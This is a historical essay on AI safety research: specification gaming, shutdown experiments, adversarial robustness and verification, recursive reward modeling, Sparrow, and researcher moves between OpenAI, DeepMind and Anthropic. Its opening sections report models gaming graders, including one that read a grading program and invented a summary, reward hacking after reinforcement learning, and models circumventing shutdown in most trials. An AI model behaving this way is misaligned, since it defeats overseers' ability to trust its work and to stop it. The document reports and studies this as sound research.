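More realistic tasks give clearer evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 was the worst and the Claude models were the best.

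They also compared four pairs of models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning on reasoning and one from after it, a comparison that Krakovna's list did not allow. In every pair, the later version gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced the gaming a lot but did not end it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise found much more reward hacking in a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning than in its sibling model.

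Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the largest shutdown experiment, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the setup. A model solved math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would shut it down. In 88 to 95 percent of trials, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and carried on with the problems. As in the off-switch grid, shutdown would keep the agent from reaching its goal, and the task gave it no reason to accept being shut down.

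When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Results varied with the instructions, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites rates of up to 97 percent for some models despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the prompt explained how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophes, since it used one harmless task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. That seems right, but the experiment is better evidence for the gridworlds paper's narrower point that an agent can learn to work around an off-switch without anyone intending it.

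A clear instruction to a model that understands language helped most in these experiments, which is closer to Christiano's approach than to a formal penalty. But his objection assumed that human judgments would replace programmed rewards. Companies went back to programmed rewards to teach models to reason, because a program can check a math answer or test code far more cheaply than a person can. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' four pairs, every model that had gone through reasoning training had trained on rewards of this kind, and gaming increased most on coding tasks.

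## Adversarial tests and proofs of robustness at DeepMind

Pushmeet Kohli's team did most of DeepMind's technical work on robustness and some of its work on assurance. His researchers usually started with a trained network or agent and a precise rule for how it should behave, whereas the AGI safety team built small worlds. Kohli's team then looked for an input that made the network or agent break the rule, or for a proof that no such input existed.

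One such rule is that a change too faint for people to notice should not affect how a network labels a photograph. Ordinary networks easily break this rule. In a talk about this research, Chongli Qin of DeepMind described a classifier that correctly recognized a panda, then labeled it a gibbon with almost 100 percent confidence after someone added a faint pattern to the picture. An attacker can choose the pattern to get almost any label, which would be more serious in a self-driving car.

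### Bridges and seat belts

In his interview with Kohli for Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin compared this work to building bridges, where nobody hires one group of engineers to build the bridge and another to stop it from falling down. Kohli agreed and rejected the idea that safety is a tax on AI development. He said that a driver without a seat belt will probably complete a one-kilometer trip, but a driver who wears one is more likely to complete a trip around the world. He also thought that capabilities research generally makes systems safer, because all of machine learning tries to turn a description of what people want into a system that does it.

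Wiblin asked whether some capabilities research should wait until safety research had caught up. Kohli said it depended on the use. He thought engineers should understand a system before they use it where mistakes are dangerous, but he saw no problem with experiments and prototypes.

Others thought that aligning very capable systems was a separate problem. Wiblin recalled that two years earlier many people had doubted that fixing current systems would help with later ones, though he heard this less often by 2019. The gridworlds paper gives a good reason for the doubt: a more capable agent will not correct a faulty reward. The bridge comparison works when everyone agrees on what the system is for, but the boat in the lagoon earned points very reliably without doing what its designers intended.

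### Searching for rare failures

Engineers usually test a system on random examples, which reveal little about rare disasters. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagined a car company that thinks one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of safe driving. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less than once every 100 million miles, the company would have to test it for at least that distance.

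The researchers wanted to focus on situations where an agent was likely to fail, but an agent that fails once in 110,000 attempts provides very few examples to learn from. They therefore used records from the agent's training, when it had failed much more often, to train a network that predicted the chance of failure from the starting conditions. Then they drew many random starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

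They tried the method on two simulated tasks, with five agents for each. In one, a car had to drive around a randomly shaped track without hitting a wall. In the other, a humanoid had to stay standing from a random starting pose.

| Median result | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
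| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes, plus 5 to train the predictor | 6 minutes, plus 70 to train the predictor |

The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than that to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one fall. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the agent. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results could not show which of those was safest.

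Adversarial testing does not directly show how common failures are, because testers deliberately choose situations likely to cause them. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each failure. If a situation x comes up in normal use with probability p(x) and testers choose it with probability q(x), a failure there counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose sharp bends make up 1 percent of tracks, but testers use them in half of 1,000 tests and see 20 crashes, all on sharp bends. Each crash counts as 1/50, so the estimated crash rate is (20/50)/1,000, or 1 in 2,500. With this method, 750 driving tests were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 tests and random testing needed 510,000.

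If the predictor overlooks some kind of failure, the estimate will often be too low. The method also assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. That is reasonable for crashes and falls, which become rarer with practice, but less so for specification gaming, which can become more common as training continues.

### Training on the worst case

When a search finds an input that fools a network, engineers can train the network on it. In adversarial training, a program looks for the most damaging small change to each training image, and the network learns to label the changed image correctly. The change can be something other than noise, such as a different skin tone. Qin described a smile classifier whose accuracy depended on people's skin tone. Training it on the worst-case changes in skin tone reduced the gap in accuracy between two groups from 33 percent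 to 3.8 percent.

Adversarial training protects a network only against the changes that the search can find. According to DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, many networks that seemed robust against weak attacks got almost nothing right against stronger ones. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A standard search, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, failed to make a network misread a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network read it as a 2.

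### Interval bound propagation

Nobody can test every possible change to an image. Kohli explained the alternative using the room he was sitting in, which contained infinitely many points but was bounded by only four walls, a floor and a ceiling. Interval bound propagation similarly starts with the lowest and highest value each input to a network can take, calculates the same limits for every neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

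As an invented example, take a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels. It has two neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The output is s = a + b − 0.7, and the network labels the picture a cat if s is positive.

| | Original picture | Each pixel can change by 0.1 | Each pixel can change by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
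| a | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| b | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| s, by interval bounds | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| True lowest value of s | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If each pixel can change by 0.1, the lowest value of a is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the lowest value of b is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The output is therefore at least 0 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, which proves that no permitted change can alter the label.

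The bound is looser than necessary because neuron a is lowest when x₂ is 0.5 and b is lowest when x₂ is 0.3, and one pixel cannot have both values. If the pixels can change by 0.2, the proof fails because the interval method gives a lower bound of −0.1, although the output never falls below 0.1. The method is sound, since anything it proves is true, but incomplete, since it cannot prove some true properties.

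A slower method can prove this case by splitting it in two. If x₁ is at least x₂, then a + b = 2x₁, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then a = 0 and b is greater than 2x₁, so the sum is again at least 0.8. Either way, s is at least 0.1. But each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion.

Gowal and colleagues kept the crude bounds and trained networks to suit them. For each training image, they calculated the worst scores the bounds allowed: the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. They then minimized

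κ × (loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

The weight κ began at 1 and fell to 1/2, while the permitted change to the image grew gradually from zero. On a small network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a rival method with more elaborate bounds.

### Verified error rates

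The verified error rate is the share of test images for which a verifier cannot prove that the network gives the correct label under every permitted change. No attack within the permitted limits can push the error rate above this figure. The table gives results for networks trained with interval bounds.

| Images | Largest change to a pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Error on unchanged images | Error found by searching for bad changes | Verified error | Previous best verified error |
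|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% | – |

In the first row, the search and the proof left only 12 of 10,000 digits undecided. The crude bounds also did nearly as well as an exact solver on networks trained this way. For MNIST at 0.3, they gave a verified error of 8.21 percent, compared with the solver's 8.05 percent. However, a rival method had a lower verified error on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by only 2/255.

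The guarantee reduced accuracy on photographs. The verified network made about three times as many errors on unchanged CIFAR-10 images as an ordinary network, which got 16.66 percent wrong. On ImageNet, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer for only about 6 percent of images, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. They presented this as the first meaningful guarantee on that collection.

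Researchers still build on the method. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combined it with adversarial training and proved their network correct on 35.84 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 32.04 percent in 2018. Most of that gain seems to come from tuning, because interval bound propagation alone now reaches 35.28 percent. A specially designed network reaches 40.39 percent. At 2/255, the figure rose more, from about 50 percent in 2018 to 65 percent.

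Melis and colleagues also tried to verify the networks they had trained only on adversarial examples. They checked ten images for each network and could not prove robustness on any of them within 1,000 seconds. The networks may still have been robust on many of those images.

### Proofs and tests in 2026

The largest comparison of verification programs is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes tests on networks that steer aircraft away from collisions, recognize traffic signs and predict when aircraft parts will wear out. The largest network has 138 million parameters, though some of its tests allow only one pixel to change. The competition also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but these have only two or three layers and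 correctly label about 60 percent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images.

The competition's language task covers even less of a language system. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only a tiny classifier that takes the list as input. In one version, the classifier must recognize when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers a box drawn around the number lists for several wordings of the same question, but other wordings may fall outside it.

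Verification programs also run out of time and make mistakes. On six image networks trained to be verifiable, the winning program failed to answer 5 percent of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds per question. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, although one unfinished program gave most of these answers.

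The most widely used models are far beyond this range. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit at roughly 10 million parameters and calls all current large language models "effectively unverifiable". Text makes the problem harder because it allows so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier with no knowledge of a model's internals may have to check every one. A practical proof has to cover a set of texts that a compact rule can describe.

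*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives such a proof for one small behavior, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2. The proof applies to a specially modified model and a specified set of prompts, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

Developers of language models therefore rely mainly on tests. In red-teaming, people or other models search for prompts that lead to harmful answers. DeepMind compared its own searches to this practice but also wanted to catch failures that arise without an attacker. For instance, its researchers had found that agents that navigated 3D mazes as well as people on average sometimes failed in surprisingly simple ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' empty file and the shutdown experiments were tests for this kind of failure in language models, but the researchers designed those situations by hand instead of using a program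 to search for the worst case.

### Choosing what to prove

Even a perfect proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A guarantee that no pixel change of up to 8/255 will alter a label does not rule out typographic attacks like those on CLIP. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the network, and the program that actually runs can differ from it. Rounding can change the answer in a borderline case, and a malicious compiler could alter the network after someone has verified it.

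Kohli thought that stating the right property would be harder than proving it, because "you can only verify what you can specify". If someone can write a concept as an equation, engineers can check whether a network is consistent with it, but nobody has an equation that defines a cat. Qin preferred near-term problems partly because she could picture the formulas and how to train a network to satisfy them. She considered long-term risks equally important, but said "my imagination fails me" when she tried to think that far ahead.

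Kohli's methods could show that a system meets a stated goal, but not that the goal is what people want. This limit supports the view that alignment is partly a separate problem. DeepMind suggested that future systems could start from a partial specification and learn more of it from people's feedback, an approach Jan Leike was working on in the AGI safety team.

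## Recursive reward modeling and the exchange of researchers between DeepMind and OpenAI

In November 2018 Jan Leike and five coauthors published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a long-term plan for learning goals from people. They proposed training systems on human feedback, then using those systems to help people judge harder tasks. Within a little over two years, Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI.

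### What to do and how to do it

Leike and his coauthors separated learning what to do from learning how to do it. The reward model learns what the user wants, and the agent learns how to get a high score from that model. The user only has to recognize a good result. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still train an agent to do one, and someone can see that a game of Go was lost without knowing which move lost it.

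The split also lets engineers replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the reward model. If the agent misbehaves, they can check whether the reward model scored the bad behavior highly or the agent simply failed to learn. Ibarz and colleagues had run this kind of check on nine Atari games. The learned reward followed the real score closely in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. When they froze one reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent's predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed.

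### Judging a novel with helpers

This method fails when people can't judge the result in a reasonable time, or at all. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. OpenAI later found that its labelers needed more than 12 hours to read a book, so comparing two novels would take over 24 hours. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons. The same number of comparisons between novels would take more than 21,600 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

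Recursive reward modeling gives the reader helpers:

1. People train models on smaller jobs, such as summarizing a plot, checking grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Most educated people can judge this work, so ordinary human feedback is enough.
2. The author agent writes two novels, and the helpers report on both.
3. The user reads the reports, perhaps with a few passages from each book, and chooses the better novel.
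4. A reward model learns from many such choices, and the author agent trains on its scores.

In general, agent A₁ learns from unaided human feedback, and each agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge the next agent, Aₖ. The helper's task has to be easier than that of the agent it helps judge. Leike and his coauthors compared this to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams.

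The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks for originality, for instance, the author agent could learn to copy a published book. The paper suggested that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looked for gaps. It left open whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether training could correct them.

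### Two assumptions and five obstacles

The plan's first assumption is that models can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and his coauthors thought this was reasonable because most people can do it, and because neural networks had already learned other concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog.

The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" supports this with the widespread belief that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find. The paper concedes that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, since someone who doesn't know whether a bridge design is safe can't tell whether "yes" is the right answer. It argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an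 explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. The obfuscated arguments that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described two years later are a reason to doubt this, because a long explanation can contain an error that nobody can find.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists five obstacles and ten possible remedies, several of which address more than one obstacle.

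| Obstacle | What could go wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to give enough | Use existing films and text; accept feedback in ordinary language; give feedback on both details and the whole; ask when the model is uncertain |
| Distribution of feedback | The agent reaches situations that nobody has judged | Keep giving feedback during training; choose networks that generalize well |
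| Reward hacking | The agent finds loopholes in the reward model or interferes with it | Search for loopholes and train on them |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake is too costly | Give feedback on imagined situations; have the agent plan ahead; block some actions outright |
| Gap between reward and result | The reward is right but the agent still behaves badly | Train on difficult cases; defer to a person when uncertain |

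"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" estimates that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million. It calls reward hacking perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach. The paper describes itself as a set of questions for finding out whether the approach could work, not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. It covers one agent and one user, and leaves aside whose preferences should count.

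The plan is closely related to OpenAI's two proposals.

| | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Splits up a question and combines the model's answers | Decides who won an argument | Judges a result with help from trained models |
| What the model learns | To predict the person's assisted answer | To win the argument | To score well on a reward model |
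| Main assumption | People can split hard tasks into easier ones | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Judging is easier than doing |

Leike and his coauthors considered their method a form of amplification that used reward modeling instead of imitation. They thought agents that imitated an expert's reasoning might be easier to understand and trust, but might not compete economically with agents trained only on results.

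### Irving and Gopher

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. According to Richard Ngo in *What just happened?*, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need some kind of body, at least a simulated one. In 2019 Ngo, Leike and Miljan Martic were training virtual characters to follow spoken or written instructions in game-like worlds. Ngo recalls that everyone at DeepMind who worked on language around that time used such worlds. He is probably overstating this, since Chris Dyer, later a coauthor of DeepMind's first large language model, had helped publish a set of questions about whole books and film scripts in 2018.

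Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, doubted that a system could learn enough from language without experience of the world. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving answered by reproducing a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". Irving argued that people have written down much of what they know from experience of the world, so a model can learn it from text. Mallaby says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance".

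In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, 105 billion more than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81 percent of the tests that allowed a comparison. It improved most on reading comprehension and fact-checking and less on mathematics and logic. It could also be wrong without any sign of doubt. In one conversation, it gave the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open and the wrong value for a famous equation, then denied any uncertainty about its answers.

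Rae and colleagues called the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work". They argued that people need language to explain subtle wishes to a machine, and that a machine needs it to explain its behavior to people. They cited amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as methods that require a model able to follow human discussion. Irving and Dario Amodei had made much the same argument at OpenAI.

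Irving probably mattered a great deal to this change, but it is hard to say how much. GPT-3 appeared the year work on Gopher started and would have drawn DeepMind's attention to language anyway. The Gopher paper also had about 80 authors. Irving helped design the model and its training, according to the paper's list of contributions, but others did most of the engineering.

### Sparrow

While others continued to scale up DeepMind's models, Irving turned to training them on human feedback. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) introduced Sparrow, a system that answers questions in conversation, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Ngo says Irving led Sparrow's development, but the paper lists him as one of three supervisors.

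DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The team changed ordinary human feedback by dividing good behavior into 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Human raters received one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then said whether they had succeeded. One reward model learned to predict these violations, and others learned which answers people preferred. The team used both kinds of score to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning.

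Second, Sparrow could search Google and show the passage it had used, so raters did not have to look up every claim. The best version wrote eight answers, half of them with search results, and used the reward models to choose one.

- Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time.
- When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time.
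- Some of the researchers checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80 percent of the answers true or mostly true.

A supported answer can still be false if the source is wrong, and Glaese and colleagues wrote that anyone looking for false answers could easily find them. Training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. The team had less data on these rules, partly because it wanted to protect the raters' well-being. When a question gave too little information to answer, Sparrow also relied on stereotypes somewhat more often than the model it started from.

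Asking about separate rules made raters' judgments more consistent. Agreement between raters was 0.53 when they checked specific rules about harm and 0.37 when they checked only whether something was harmful, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Separate rules help when a judgment is vague, but not when it requires knowledge the rater lacks.

The team chose to work on dialogue partly to prepare for using dialogue to supervise other models. In an exchange included in the paper, several researchers discuss one of Sparrow's answers to a user who wanted a boyfriend. One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, a second pointed out that it had not, and a third noticed a different flaw. Glaese and colleagues thought capable models could eventually make such corrections, with debate as the adversarial version of this. Sparrow's search results gave raters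 some help, but no second model criticized its answers.

### Leike and the book summaries

Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021 and took over the team that Christiano was leaving. That September, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reported the team's first large test of models that help people judge other work. Its summarizer closely resembles the plot helper in the 2018 example.

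A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group, which left about 20 summaries for the book. Two more rounds reduced these to about three and then to one. The model also saw its summaries of earlier parts of the book for context.

Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on both. After the first round, labelers read the model's earlier summaries instead of the book. Reading and summarizing a whole book took them more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

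To test the result, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion weights, got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and they mixed up characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

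The experiment also compared training on human feedback with training on careful human writing, which the 2020 work on Reddit posts had not done. On the opening passages of books, a model with 6 billion weights did better after training on 10,000 written examples and 10,000 comparisons than after training on 20,000 written examples. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as written examples.

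### Where the errors built up

Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the output of any single step. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks a woman for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler in the next round would see the summary but not the passage, and so would have to accept the marriage proposal as correct.

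The mistakes also made the human feedback worse, because labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they read were incoherent. Training on all rounds worked no better than training only on the first dozen or so passages of each book and their combined summary. The last model trained on all rounds was worse than the one before it. The team never found out why and could not rule out a programming error.

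Some of this came from the experiment's design. The researchers considered letting labelers go back to the original text but decided against it, because the models could not read enough text at once and it would have made the labelers' work harder. In the 2018 plan, the user judges the novel itself and the helpers only assist. The book experiment therefore shows that errors build up when people rely entirely on a helper's account, but it does not show that errors must build up when people can check that account.

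Splitting the task causes another problem that better checking might not solve. A detail in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and a growing resentment may consist of small moments that no chapter summary would mention. Someone who reads only one part cannot know that such details matter.

### Models that criticize summaries

The team next trained models to help evaluators by finding faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained both to write summaries on a given topic and to criticize them. In one example, a summary said that a story about a king took place in a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that it should have said the story takes place in a video game, since the king was "Minecraft Steve".

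Labelers looked for flaws in summaries either alone or with up to eight criticisms from the model. With help they found about 50 percent more flaws, in roughly the same time per flaw. Some people had written summaries with a deliberate, hidden flaw, which labelers found 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. Labelers do not seem to have accepted the model's suggestions blindly, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted ones.

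Larger models criticized their own summaries better, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them, and a model that can't describe a flaw it detects is of little use to a human judge. When they picked the best of several summaries, using a model's scores for whether each one contained a flaw worked better than using the severity of the flaws the model described in words. This difference did not shrink as models grew.

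The experiment tested one step of recursive reward modeling, whether a helper improves human judgment. It did not go on to train a new model on the improved judgments. The book project trained on judgments made with a model's help, but its helper supplied the material to be judged rather than pointing out mistakes. Ngo writes that the "next thing" after RLHF never came, "to a first approximation". These two projects are partial exceptions, because each built part of the method on a realistic task.

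### From helping judges to doing research

OpenAI published its overall approach to alignment research in 2022. According to Jacob Hilton in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, one of its long-term goals was an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This would be a system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, partly by doing some of that research itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had also aimed at a "minimal viable product", but used the term for a method good enough to align agents in practice.

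Leike now works at Anthropic. Ngo, a critic outside the company, says it has pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research, and guesses that Leike played a significant part because Leike had long argued for it. Ngo objects that making models better at alignment research is very similar to making them better at capabilities research. The 2018 plan has the same problem, because an agent that could run experiments, write a good paper and review other agents' papers would be useful to capabilities researchers as well as alignment researchers.

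### What moved with each researcher

Irving came to DeepMind with a belief about language models and some idea of OpenAI's progress with them. DeepMind already had RLHF, which researchers at both labs had developed together in 2017. He kept his long-term interest in debate, but the Sparrow paper still treated debate as future work.

His departure had less effect on OpenAI, where Christiano's team continued the work on human feedback and Barnes's group continued to test debate.

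At OpenAI, Leike mainly gained a team that, according to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, had already begun to study model-assisted tasks under Christiano. The book paper lists Leike and Christiano as managers, and everyone who wrote it except Leike had also worked on the 2020 summarization paper. Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of both amplification and recursive reward modeling. Leike's plan was so close to the one OpenAI was already using that his arrival changed the leadership of the work more than its content.

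DeepMind also continued to draw on his ideas after he left. Its Gopher and Sparrow papers, both published later, cite recursive reward modeling alongside OpenAI's two proposals. A larger group outside the safety team continued DeepMind's work on instructions for virtual characters. The main change in DeepMind's approach was that it now tested human feedback on large language models, as OpenAI had done since 2019.

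## The departures of 2020 and 2021 in staff records and first-hand accounts

Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike changed employers separately, but at the end of 2020 a group left OpenAI together to start a competitor, Anthropic. Others left for other places around the same time. On 29 December, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Staff had heard the news at a meeting earlier that month.

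Staff records show that the people behind only some of OpenAI's safety work left to found Anthropic, though people often say the whole safety team did.

### Who left

Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that the company began with seven people who moved over together from OpenAI. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, also lists seven founders. But Keach Hagey and Berber Jin write in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, also published by To Vima, that the Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees left within weeks.

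These figures are compatible if some of the people who left became Anthropic's first employees rather than founders. In 2022, someone outside OpenAI compiled a list of departures from public information and warned that LinkedIn profiles are a poor guide to what people contributed. Most of the roles in the table below come from that list.

| Person | Last role at OpenAI | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Founder of Anthropic |
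| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Founder of Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Founder of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability (Clarity team) | Founder of Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Founder of Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Led research on scaling laws with Kaplan | Founder of Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant | Founder of Anthropic |
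| Benjamin Mann | Worked on GPT-3; member of security and safety working groups | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff, safety | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team | Anthropic |
| Danny Hernandez | Policy team | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Not listed | Anthropic |
| Kamal Ndousse | Not listed | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of language-model alignment (Reflection team) | Founded the Alignment Research Center |

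Thirteen people in the table went to Anthropic, about as many as Hagey and Jin count. Some of the last six may have left after the founders did. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, calls Mann a co-founder too. Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large philanthropic foundation and had married Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board.

Most of the seven founders were not mainly safety researchers, but the group had done more safety research than their last jobs suggest. Four of them (Dario Amodei, Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan) had co-written the scaling-laws paper. Clark worked on policy, and Daniela Amodei oversaw both the safety and the policy teams. In December 2020 only Olah was running a technical safety team day to day. However, Brown had also worked on the 2017 human-feedback experiments, and Dario Amodei had built OpenAI's first safety team.

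### The seven members of the Reflection team

*Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which Jacob Hilton wrote in August 2022 while working at OpenAI, disputes the claim that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Hilton counted seven people on the Reflection team, the main alignment group apart from interpretability, at the time of the split. Four of them were still at OpenAI when he wrote, and none were at Anthropic.

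Hilton took the seven names from the 2020 summarization paper. Dario Amodei also co-wrote that paper, so Hilton must have counted him as an executive rather than a team member. By Hilton's count, three of the seven had left OpenAI in about 20 months, including Christiano, the team's leader.

Hilton accepted that the common statement was much closer to the truth for interpretability. Several members of Olah's team had stayed at OpenAI, but most of them no longer worked on interpretability, and most of the company's research on the subject had stopped, though Nick Cammarata later started another project there. Olah's departure still damaged interpretability research at OpenAI more than Christiano's damaged the work on human feedback, which Leike took over within weeks.

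Readers of Hilton's post replied that his count was accurate but misleading, partly because many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety worked in other jobs, including engineering. One of these critics had heard that Amodei took two of OpenAI's four best engineers with him. The critic also believed that others left because they no longer expected to do good safety research at OpenAI without Amodei. Some of them joined Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on alignment, and some, like Christiano, set up on their own.

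The other reason was seniority. A count of seven people gives Christiano the same weight as the newest member of his team, and it omits the two executives above him, one of whom had led OpenAI's safety research before he did.

Both critics admitted that they had little or no inside information, and one said he might be "totally wrong". They also knew that their picture was incomplete because OpenAI had hired people worried about AI in 2021, including Leike and Richard Ngo from DeepMind. Hilton did not dispute the criticism, and added a note saying that his count alone was not meant to give a complete picture of the split, which was "more complicated than I am able to explain here".

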